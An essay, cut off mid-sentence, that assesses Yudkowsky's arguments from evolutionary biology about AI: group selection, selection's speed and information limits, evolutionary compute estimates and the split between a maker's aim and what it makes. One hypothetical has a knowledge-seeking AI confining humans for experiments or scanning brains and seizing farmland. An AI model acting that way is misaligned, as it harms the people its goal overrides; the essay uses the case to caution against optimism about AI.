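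The experiment is still a good example of an outcome that a well-meaning planner would overlook. Cannibalism helps the cannibal, which gets a meal and has fewer rivals. When Wade selected for small populations, selection between groups and selection within them both favoured cannibalism. Yudkowsky leaves out the equally informative lines selected for large populations, in which selection between groups made the beetles eat each other less. Whether selection between groups had a gruesome or a fairly benign result depended on which populations Wade kept.

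### Starting from the answer

Yudkowsky attributed the biologists' mistake to starting from their conclusion. They liked the idea of foxes living in balance with rabbits, and they looked for a reason why evolution would produce it. They found one in group selection and did not ask what else group selection might favour. If they had, he thought, they would have thought of something like cannibalism long before restraint.

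*Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007) describes a general human habit of arguing, often skilfully, that almost any goal supports the policy one already prefers. Yudkowsky imagines someone whose moral principles require laptops for everybody and who could spend a million dollars on a gem-studded laptop for himself or on 5,000 cheap ones for other people. His principles obviously favour the cheap laptops, but he may still find a way to argue that they favour the gem-studded one. Evolution is a useful corrective because nobody chose its criterion, and biologists can observe what that criterion produces.

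The next year, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) added an explanation of why the unpleasant answer never occurs to people. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a tribe that expects a food shortage. Someone might suggest that each couple stop at one child, but nobody would suggest that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's, especially the girls. A brain goes almost directly to plans that rank high by its owner's preferences, rather than listing every possible plan and rejecting the bad ones. But the ranking depends on the criterion. If the criterion is which alleles become more common, eating other animals' young can rank far above having fewer of one's own.

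The same post explains why the mistake is hard to notice. A biologist who said "I would have made foxes restrain their breeding, so evolution will too" would be easy to correct. The group selectionists instead argued in technical terms that natural selection's own criterion favoured restraint. Yudkowsky thought that people evolved the skill of making such arguments in politics, where those who could persuade the tribe that its interests matched their own did better. These arguments can work on a tribe because its members listen, but they affect natural selection no more than a plea for the dying elephants would.

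This diagnosis is about what other people were thinking, and Yudkowsky gives no letters, interviews or drafts to support it. A more ordinary explanation also fits. Wynne-Edwards wanted to know why some animals he had seen failed to breed, and in 1962 nobody had yet worked out how demanding the conditions for group selection were. Sterelny, in *Return of the Group*, credits John Maynard Smith (1964) and Williams (1966) with showing that the theory's assumptions looked very implausible once spelled out. Goodnight blames a general weakness in studying a trait until a plausible story about its origin emerges, which is that many stories will usually fit. A biologist could choose the wrong story this way without finding the result beautiful.

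One case doesn't fit Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Tooby describes an early theory of the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who argued that warfare and male supremacy had spread among human societies as a form of population control, through selection between cultures. Harris and his co-author William Divale included the killing of infant girls in this system. Harris was a group selectionist who had thought of something close to Yudkowsky's unthinkable plan, and he could hardly have chosen it for its beauty. Tooby still considers the theory a mistake. Wishful thinking may explain the mistake about the foxes, but a habit of assuming that societies and species regulate their own numbers would explain both mistakes.

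### The same mistake about AI

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* mentions AI only briefly, though Yudkowsky says it has a "fairly heavy subtext" about unfriendly AI. In his work he sometimes met people who assumed outright that an AI would do what they would do. He thought that if they were told an AI might not work like that, they would keep their conclusion and come up with a reason why any AI had to reason as they did.

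As an invented example, suppose a person hopes that a very powerful AI will leave humanity alone, and argues that an AI that wanted only scientific knowledge would protect people because they are so interesting to study. The AI could learn about people by keeping eight billion of them free and comfortable, but it could also keep a few thousand for experiments, or record everyone's brain and use the farmland for telescopes. The hopeful person may never think of these alternatives, just as the group selectionists did not think of cannibalism. Nothing in the AI's goal ranks them below the pleasant option, and the telescope option may well rank above it, since the telescopes would also produce knowledge.

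Checking an argument in this way requires knowing the criterion. Biologists know which criterion natural selection applies, and they can test their predictions on millions of species. Someone forecasting the behaviour of a future AI may not know what it will aim at or how well it will pursue that aim. They can still use the method to show that an argument for a kind AI fails, but not to predict what the AI will do instead. Yudkowsky calls even the beetle result "massively obvious in retrospect", but he does not mention anyone who predicted it. If the method helps people avoid mistakes, it should sometimes help them predict such results in advance.

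How strongly the warning applies also depends on how much human material went into a system. Yudkowsky defined the fallacy as expecting one's own brain to predict something whose causes are so different from a brain's that there is no reason to think the prediction will work. Language models learn partly by predicting text that people wrote, so asking what a person would write next is often a good way to predict their output, and doing so does not fall under his definition. The warning applies much more strongly to a program that searches for the highest score on some measure, because its search need not involve human writing.

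Yudkowsky offered no evidence that people who know evolutionary biology make better forecasts about AI. Studying evolution could even encourage a different mistake, since someone who spends years studying how animals compete may come to expect an AI to be selfish and territorial, as Boudry and Friederich warned. His account of optimism can also apply to people who dread AI, who can start from the outcome they fear most and find a reason why any goal would lead to it.

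### The return of group selection

Many biologists never accepted that Williams had settled the matter. David Sloan Wilson published a new theory of group selection in 1975, and its supporters now usually speak of multilevel selection, meaning that selection can act on both individuals and groups. According to Scientific American, he and the biologist E. O. Wilson gave this guideline in 2007: adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine that adaptation. In one experiment, some bacteria secreted a polymer that held them together in a floating mat, near the oxygen at the surface. Bacteria that made no polymer got the same benefit without using resources to make it, but if they became too common, the mat sank and all the bacteria died.

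If group selection works after all, Yudkowsky's main example of a biological blunder may look much weaker. The best evidence for group selection comes from laboratories. Goodnight listed a dozen studies, several of them Wade's, and every one found a significant response to selection between groups. The responses were larger than the classical models suggest, likely because in many early models the members of all the successful groups were mixed together before forming new ones, which erased most of the differences between groups. Wade kept the groups apart, so differences could build up over several rounds.

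Another reason is that group selection can act on how individuals affect each other. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for traits such as population size. The selected communities came to differ, but the differences disappeared when he separated the species. When he gave each selected species a partner from an unselected strain, the differences in how many beetles emigrated came back, but the differences in population size did not. The differences in population size therefore depended on pairing the two selected strains, and selection on individuals within one species could not have preserved that pairing.

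In Prosocial World, Wilson traced the claim that groups must be tiny to older models in which one gene directly makes its bearer selfish or altruistic. Real groups can start out nearly identical and still become very different as their members interact. This is a fair criticism of the simulation Yudkowsky relied on, whose result about groups of 25 and 50 does not establish a general law. Wilson also complained that the experiments had hardly changed most biologists' minds.

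However, in laboratory experiments the experimenter picks the groups, and the dispute is mainly about what happens in nature. Pinker argued that many supposed cases of group selection involve traits that also benefit the individual, which ordinary selection can explain. A tendency to make real sacrifices for unrelated group members could spread only if groups produced new groups faster than their members had babies. He thought this was possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

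Sex ratios provide a test of whether selection between groups can overcome selection within them. Yudkowsky and Bloom, in *Group Selection*, compare a group whose mothers each have two sons and two daughters with one whose mothers each have one son and three daughters. The second group has 50 per cent more grandchildren, so selection between groups should favour daughters. But when males are scarce, a mother who has sons gets more grandchildren than her neighbours, so selection within groups favours equal numbers. Humans have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, and Yudkowsky and Bloom conclude that selection within groups has easily won in our species. It doesn't win in some mites and wasps, where the offspring of one or a few mothers mate among themselves before the daughters leave, and mothers have mostly daughters. Goodnight counts explaining these skewed ratios among the successes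 of group selection.

The myxoma virus, which is something like a predator of rabbits, even evolved to be less deadly to them. Australia released it in 1950 to kill its rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become the most common. Mosquitoes carry the virus mainly from living rabbits, so a strain that kills quickly has less time to spread. The viruses inside one rabbit usually descend from the few that arrived in a bite, so they are closely related to each other and differ a lot from those in other rabbits. Goetz mentions these viruses as an example of group selection. The virus became milder only as far as this helped it spread, and the milder strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

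Yudkowsky's historical claim therefore holds in a narrower form. He had acknowledged the revival in 2007, and he was right that the original theory failed. Even biologists who support multilevel selection agree. Goodnight lists Wynne-Edwards's account of population control among the "dismal failures", and Peter Turchin calls the old view naive. The practical advice also holds. Anyone who wants to know whether a virus will become milder has to work out who benefits, how closely related they are and how the virus travels, rather than hope that the rabbits live or assume that they will die.

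Some of Yudkowsky's readers, and at times Yudkowsky himself, applied the advice more crudely. When Goetz suggested that some human biases might have evolved because they make society work better, Yudkowsky replied, "ERROR: POSTULATION OF GROUP SELECTION IN MAMMALS DETECTED". Goetz later added a dissenting section to the LessWrong wiki page on the subject, and another editor removed it because the opinion was not common enough. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* is more careful, saying that even if a lunatic suggests an answer, one should be able to weigh the evidence for and against it. Similarly, a pleasant forecast about AI may have a sound argument behind it even if it began as a wish.

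## The view that evolution is slow and blind and engineers are not

Yudkowsky thought that people overestimate the skill of natural selection, as the group selectionists had overestimated its goodwill. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he argued that natural selection is so much simpler than a human brain that biologists can calculate how inefficient it is. If it is as slow as their formulas imply, we can't use the billions of years it took to produce human intelligence to estimate how long engineers would need.

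### How long an improvement takes to spread

A new allele whose carriers have 1.03 times as many children as other members of the population has an advantage, *s*, of 0.03. If it spreads at all, it takes on average about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach fixation, where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. That is 768 generations for a population of 100,000 and 875 for 500,000, so making the population five times as large adds only 107 generations. Yudkowsky puts the human population in hunter-gatherer times at a million. An allele with an advantage of 1 per cent needs 2,763 generations to spread through a population of that size, or about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

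The formula follows from the same arithmetic as the story of the swimming blobs. The allele starts in one individual out of *N*, and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per generation. Reaching half the population takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations. The non-carriers then have to shrink from half the population to the last individual, which takes about as long again. (Textbooks usually count copies of the gene, of which each animal has two, so they write 2*N* for *N*. That would add 46 generations to the 768.)

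Natural selection is slow because an allele spreads only through its carriers' offspring. Yudkowsky compared it to Henry Ford having to make one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more, and repeat this until he reached a million. A real manufacturer with good returns attracts investors and imitators, who multiply the product much faster.

Most helpful mutations never reach fixation. A single new copy of an allele with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of doing so, a result that goes back to a 1927 paper by the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. An allele with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has about a 6 per cent chance, whatever the size of the population. It is most likely to be lost at the start, when only a few individuals carry it. If the number of copies each carrier passes on follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.03, the first carrier has a 36 per cent chance of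 passing on none. Let π be the chance that a copy's line of descent never dies out. The line dies out only if all the lines from its offspring do, which gives 1 − π = e^(−(1+*s*)π). For small *s*, the solution is close to π = 2*s*.

The same mutation can happen again. Yudkowsky assumed one copying error per hundred million DNA bases in each generation, so in a population of a million, a particular base mutates about once every hundred generations. Each new copy of the mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, which makes the average wait for one that does about 1,700 generations. That is longer than the 921 generations the allele then takes to reach fixation.

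### Genes that wait for other genes

Complex adaptations take longer still, because a gene may be useless until another gene is common. Suppose allele B gives a 5 per cent advantage to animals that also carry allele A, and no advantage to the rest. While only 1 per cent of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading to the whole population is 0.1 per cent. Once every animal carries A, B's chance is 10 per cent, so B is a hundred times more likely to succeed if it appears after A has spread. Yudkowsky imagined A taking a thousand generations to spread, B another thousand, an improved version of A a thousand more, and so on until a new complex adaptation existed after several million years.

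These waits add up only for parts that depend on one another. Alleles for sharper eyesight, thicker fur and disease resistance can all spread at the same time, and sexual reproduction can combine them in the same animals. Natural selection is slow at any one sequence of changes, but it can work on a great many sequences at once.

Yudkowsky added that one species can't copy another's inventions, so a better venom in snakes does nothing for foxes or lions. This is true of snakes and foxes, but bacteria do pass genes to other species, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

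### What a designer can do

Yudkowsky contrasted all this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain how people do it, and guessed that scientists couldn't either. But he listed several things that human designers can do and natural selection can't:

- design a part now because a later part will need it
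- change several interdependent parts at the same time
- learn from a single test
- find the part that is causing trouble and reason about it in the abstract
- decide which changes are worth trying, instead of waiting for a lucky accident

The programmer can also post the code on the internet, where anyone can use it the same day. An engineer with these abilities would have turned the human retina around long ago. Yudkowsky quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. He conceded that biology was still ahead in some ways, since nobody could build a machine the size of a butterfly that makes copies of itself.

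Yudkowsky's list describes someone who understands the thing they are designing, like the programmer writing ordinary code whom he had in mind in 2007. Engineers who build neural networks write the training program and choose the data, but gradient descent then sets the billions of numbers inside the network. The engineers can plan the training with all the foresight on the list, but they can't plan the network's inner parts that way.

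Steve Omohundro drew a related contrast between evolution and an AI that redesigns itself. In a talk on "The Basic AI Drives" in Memphis, Omohundro (2008) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep paying to travel in a circle and never be better off. Natural selection tends to remove such a flaw when competitors exploit it, but it acts only on flaws that something in the environment exposes. In another talk that month, Omohundro described a bird that returned for months to attack its own reflection in his car's bumper. Its ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper, so selection had never corrected the mistake.

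Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every weakness in itself, including those nobody had yet exploited, and to fix any that did not take too many resources. This assumes the AI can understand its own workings. A system with billions of learned parameters might have as much trouble inspecting its own workings as its makers have.

These contrasts remove one reason for expecting AI to advance slowly, which is that evolution was slow. They don't show that AI will advance quickly, because engineers also have to run tests, wait for hardware and abandon ideas that fail.

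### The 25-megabyte limit

But natural selection has had 3.85 billion years, and a slow process can achieve a lot in that time. Yudkowsky tried to answer this objection the next day in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) by calculating how much useful information selection could gain and protect.

He first estimated how much information selection can add per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one child in eight. That amounts to three bits, because each bit halves the number of possibilities. He thought one bit was about right for mammals, as if each pair had four children and selection kept the best two. He took one bit per generation as the limit for a mammal species' whole gene pool, because selection on all the alleles has to come from the same limited number of deaths.

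He then considered harmful mutations. Copying errors keep introducing them, and selection has to remove them as fast as they arrive. A mutation that always kills its carrier disappears at once, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 may spread to 10,000 animals before it causes a death. Each new harmful mutation therefore leads to one death on average, however mild its effect, a rule biologists call "one mutation, one death".

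At an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, an animal with 10⁸ meaningful bases receives about one new harmful mutation. If half of all offspring die, there is one death for each survivor, so Yudkowsky concluded that selection could protect at most about 10⁸ meaningful bases. Each base is one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the limit is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so on this calculation about 97 per cent of them had to be junk.

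In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that engineers can protect data with error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly so that a machine can repair damage. Evolution had apparently never produced such codes for the genome as a whole. Aaronson thought that, if the argument was right, either surpassing billions of years of evolution should be easier for computers than expected, or 25 megabytes was enough for almost anything. Yudkowsky joked in reply that his own work in artificial intelligence was an "amazing and completely unrelated coincidence".

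Yudkowsky also wrote a short program to check his limit. In the simulation, each pair of parents had four children, who inherited a random mixture of their parents' genes, and the better half of the children survived. The results did not match his calculation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that was true in general, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning at the top of the post advising readers not to cite his calculation.

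### One death can remove many mutations

A summary on the LessWrong wiki explains the mistake by noting that even if each new mutation leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations. A reader called Fly had made this point in the comments with the example of two stags, one that inherits many good alleles and mates, and another that inherits many bad ones and fails to mate, which removes all the bad ones together.

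The size of this effect depends on how unevenly the mutations are distributed. Let μ be the chance of an error per base per generation, *G* the number of meaningful bases, and *n* the average number of harmful mutations an animal carries.

- Copying errors add μ*G* harmful mutations per animal in each generation.
- If animals mate at random, their offspring inherit the mutations more or less independently of one another. The number per animal then varies around *n* with a standard deviation of about √*n*.
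- If selection removes exactly the worse half of the animals, the survivors carry about 0.8√*n* fewer mutations than the average before selection.
- The population is in balance when selection removes as many as errors add, so μ*G* = 0.8√*n*. Squaring both sides gives *n* ≈ 1.6μ²*G*².

The damaged share of the genome, *n*/*G*, is therefore about 1.6μ²*G*. It stays small as long as *G* is well below 1/μ². If each death removed only one mutation, selection could remove mutations as fast as they arose only while μ*G* was about 1 or less, which would limit *G* to about 1/μ.

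With a mutation rate of μ = 10⁻⁸ per base, the limit rises from around 10⁸ bases to around 10¹⁶. If all 3 billion bases in the human genome were meaningful, each child would receive about 30 new harmful mutations, and the average person would end up carrying about 1,400, a tiny fraction of the total number of bases. People who failed to reproduce would carry about 60 more than those who succeeded, so each failure to reproduce would remove about as many mutations as 60 deaths did in Yudkowsky's calculation.

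These assumptions overstate how efficiently natural selection removes harmful mutations. Accidents and infections kill many animals with few harmful mutations, and nothing in nature ranks a whole generation and removes the bottom half.

Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, derived both limits more formally. He imagined a geneticist in prison who sends a message by breeding fruit flies, while a colleague outside catches a single fly and reads its genome. If the genome is short enough for most offspring to be perfect copies, the message can contain at most about 0.7/μ bits. With sexual reproduction and a very long genome, the limit is about 0.1/μ². The breeder reaches it by spreading the message over an enormous number of positions in the genome, making each only slightly more likely to hold one letter than another. Without sexual reproduction, the limit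 is far lower, on the order of 1/μ times the logarithm of the population size.

At μ = 10⁻⁸, reaching the higher limit would take a genome of far more than 400 trillion bases and a population of more than 25 million. No mammal's genome is nearly that long, so genome length would keep a mammal from reaching the limit.

### Worden against MacKay

The figure of one bit per generation came from Robert Worden's "A Speed Limit for Evolution" (1995). Worden measured the information in observable traits. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. He argued that if each pair has *K* offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(*K*/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sexual reproduction.

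David MacKay, a British physicist, contradicted this in 1999. In his model, a genome consists of *G* bits, each of them good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population gained about one bit per generation without sexual reproduction and on the order of √*G* bits with it. Much as with harmful mutations, mixing the parents' genomes keeps producing a spread of about √*G* between individuals, so removing the worse half shifts the average by a similar amount. For a genome of 100 million bits, the model allows a gain of about 10,000 bits per generation.

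Worden replied in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He accepted that his original argument was not a rigorous proof but rejected MacKay's assumption that the effects of good genes simply add up. Cells depend on chains of chemical reactions in which each step needs its own enzyme, and one missing enzyme can make the others useless. Eyes and brains also need many parts to fit together. Worden concluded that the human brain has gained very little design information in the past 2 million years compared with what mammalian brains already had. At one bit per generation and 25 years per generation, the total would be 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Such a small total would be encouraging for anyone trying to get from an ape's intelligence to a human's.

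Worden is right that MacKay's model doesn't fit a mechanism that fails completely without one of its parts. But the model can handle genes whose effects multiply. Ranking animals by the product of many factors gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms, so removing the worse half still works in much the same way.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measured information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. The gain per generation can't exceed the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals. The limit doubles in species where selection acts on both parents. Earlier limits left out the population size, so for a population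 of 10,000 the new limit is at least 10,000 times higher.

A population comes close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura, a Japanese geneticist who studied the question in 1961, and Worden found much stricter limits because their models left out chance. A new allele is guaranteed to reach fixation in one generation only if no one but its carriers breeds, and this uses as many bits as it gains. Weak selection slightly alters the odds of something chance would otherwise decide, which uses far fewer bits for each bit gained. In one simulation, a population of 40 with 1,000 genes under weak selection maintained 88 bits while using 0.0012 bits per generation. The genes' effects on fitness multiplied, so Worden's complaint about addition doesn't apply to that simulation. Hledík's doctoral thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization*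 (Hledík, 2024), has an appendix on how genetic drift, the chance changes in how common alleles are, violates Worden's limit.

Under the new limit, selection could in theory accumulate information equal to a tenth of the human genome's capacity in about a million generations, or 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Researchers still don't know how much information a real genome can maintain.

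Yudkowsky's limit may also be too low in practice. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that selection preserves 8.2 per cent of the human genome, or about 250 million bases. That is two and a half times his limit, though each of these bases probably holds less than two bits because different sequences can do the same job.

Yudkowsky's contrast between selection and engineers does not depend on the 25-megabyte figure, because a single allele still needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread, and selection still can't plan. A weaker form of Aaronson's conclusion also holds. Three billion bases at two bits each make 750 megabytes, so the DNA that guides the growth of a human brain would fit on a couple of compact discs, though cells have to interpret that DNA and the brain learns a great deal after birth. But Yudkowsky was wrong to think a species can make only one bit of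 progress at a time.

### If a blind process made intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that if a process as clumsy as natural selection produced human intelligence, perhaps engineers can produce it too. He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the argument depends on two further premises. The first is that engineers can solve the kind of problem evolution solved, and reasonably soon. Evolution can't show this, and anyone confident enough of it doesn't need the argument from evolution. The second is that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

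Human existence doesn't prove that second claim. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them.

How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from everyone who exists. Her chance of being in those rooms is 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed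 tails, so she should consider heads a hundred times as likely. The self-indication assumption adds that her own existence favours possibilities with more people. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to evolve, because there would be far more observers if intelligence evolved more easily. Some people will distrust such a confident conclusion from so little evidence. On the self-sampling assumption, human existence is no evidence either way, since every evolved observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Supporters of the self-sampling assumption need evidence that this selection effect does not distort.

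Abilities that evolved more than once provide some evidence about how much luck it takes to evolve intelligence. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so our existence doesn't explain why they did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also intelligent, though their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system is therefore unlikely to require fantastic luck. But nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, and no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, so luck could still have been needed to produce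 the wormlike ancestor or to get from a crow's abilities to a human's.

The timing of human evolution is another clue to how many hard steps it required. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and supposed that we hear only about those who succeed. In successful attempts, each hard lock takes about the same time, however hard it is, and about that much time is typically left at the end. Earth took roughly 4.5 billion years to produce humans and may have had about a billion habitable years left. If evolution had needed many steps that each normally took longer than a planet's habitable life, the time left should have been shorter. Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one such step happened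 in the 6 million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

The British physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this model, had used the timing to argue that intelligent life is rare. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if evolution naturally took about as long as the Sun allows. Shulman and Bostrom judged that the evidence as a whole rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

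Since 2012, engineers have provided more direct evidence by building AI systems that now match or beat skilled people at much of mathematics and programming, so those abilities were within engineers' reach. This doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily, because the engineers started with human brains and a vast amount of human writing.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Engineers could in principle also copy evolution by simulating it until intelligence appeared. To estimate the computation required, Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment. Simulating one neuron for a second takes from about one operation, in a very abstract model, to about 10¹⁰ in a detailed one.

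They concluded that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. By their own inputs, the lower figure should be 10³⁴, which is one operation per second for each of 10²⁵ neurons, sped up a billion times. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. They estimated that ordinary computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of growth would bring it close to 10³¹ but still short of 10³⁴ by a factor of about a thousand.

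In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She multiplied about 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the nervous systems alive at one time, by about 10¹⁶ seconds. This was one of six estimates she combined in her forecast, and she gave it a weight of 10 per cent.

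AI models have needed far less computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with about 3 × 10²³ operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had needed under 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. The table multiplies Shulman and Bostrom's speeds by the number of seconds in a year to give totals that can be compared with these figures.

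| Estimate | Total operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower figure as published | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 trillion times as many |
| Lower figure worked out from their inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ times as many |
| Their upper figure | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁵ times as many |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ times as many |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 per cent as many |
| GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | a fifth as many |
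| Most Claude models released in 2026, according to Kaplan | under 10²⁶ | fewer |

The figures for AI models cover only their training, not the years of research behind it. But even if experiments, failed attempts and earlier models used a thousand times as much computation as the training did, Cotra's total would still be about a trillion times larger.

Much of the difference probably comes from waste in natural selection. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often selects against it, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Much of it acts on parasites and immune systems as they adapt to each other. Animals also keep producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers who avoided such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good way to choose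 between these figures. Gradient descent avoids much of this waste by adjusting all of a network's parameters together.

Rerunning evolution could also take more computation than the table shows. The estimates cover nervous systems but not the bodies and surroundings that the animals would need. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through exceptional luck, engineers might have to simulate many planets before one produced it.

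### Learning from what evolved minds wrote

Language models learn from trillions of words, most of them written by people, whose brains are products of natural selection. Comparing the models' training with all of evolution is therefore a little like comparing the effort of photocopying a book with the effort of writing it.

A rough calculation shows how much thought lay behind those words. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each lived for a billion seconds, or 32 years, their brains did the equivalent of 10³⁵ operations, a billion times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Only a small part of that thinking went into writing, but the writing includes discoveries that took many generations.

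The training figures therefore show that capable AI is feasible in a world that already contains human writing, as ours does. They don't show that engineers have repeated evolution's achievement with a tiny fraction of the computation. Moravec and Chalmers asked the practical question of whether people could build intelligent machines, and people can do that without starting from a lifeless planet.

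It is harder to say how far AI depends on human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, and beat some of the strongest programs in the world. Each game gave it a clear result to learn from. Language models, by contrast, learn from far more language than children do. A child hears at most something like 100 million words by the age of 13. Sight, touch and conversation help children learn, but evolution also seems to have given them a way of learning from limited experience that the training of language models has not reproduced.

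Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs and proving theorems. The more a model learns this way, the less its ability depends on human writing. AI systems have already proved theorems that no person had proved.

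## The view that a maker's aim is not passed on to what it makes

Yudkowsky also used the clumsiness of natural selection to explain human desires. For billions of years, the only criterion for selection has been how well our ancestors' genes spread, yet selection produced people who love chocolate, friends and Bach, and who use condoms. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes this as one goal that splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". In the Vernor Vinge novel that the title refers to, godshatter is the pieces of a god's mind left inside a man.

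### The taste for sugar

Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them got more of the calories they needed. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky tells the history of this taste as a list. Adam liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, then Barbara did the same, then Charlie, and 2,763 generations later the allele had reached fixation. (That is his formula's figure for a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million.)

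Today a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors ate. The same taste now leads people to overeat, and Yudkowsky thought this could leave them with fewer dates and, in the end, fewer children. Overeating has been common for too few generations for selection to have changed the taste. *Adaptation Executors*, a LessWrong entry, points out that if taste buds aimed at reproduction, people on a diet of cheeseburgers would begin to find lettuce delicious.

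Yudkowsky compared taste buds to a toaster. A toaster's designer wants it to make toast, but the toaster itself has no such aim, so it will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf. Taste buds did not even have a designer with an aim. "Sugar tastes good so that we will reproduce" is shorthand for a long history of who ate what and who had children.

The underlying distinction comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1990), who argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions cannot have caused an animal's present design. Selection built that design from what worked in the past, and the design still works only where the present resembles the past. They were responding to researchers in the 1980s who explained behaviour by what it contributes to fitness now. Austin Hughes, for example, called appeals to past advantages methodologically weak, and Robin Dunbar suggested that varied social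 systems might all follow from one rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible.

Tooby and Cosmides traced the mistaken belief that people aim to maximize their fitness to a confusion between two levels. Selection is a feedback process that looks a little like goal-seeking, and some mechanisms in the brain really do seek goals, so it is easy to assume that both have the same goal. A reader of Soares (2022), *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, recalled that only the most naive researchers had ever believed this, but Tooby and Cosmides complained that their colleagues were treating a useful metaphor as established fact.

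### Why selection did not build the goal in

Yudkowsky imagined creatures that cared only about inclusive genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden, and then kill herself. He thought such a creature was possible in principle. An animal that wants descendants and knows it will starve without food has a reason to eat, though people had objected to him that it would starve without a separate drive to eat.

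*Thou Art Godshatter* explains in three steps why selection produced nothing of the kind:

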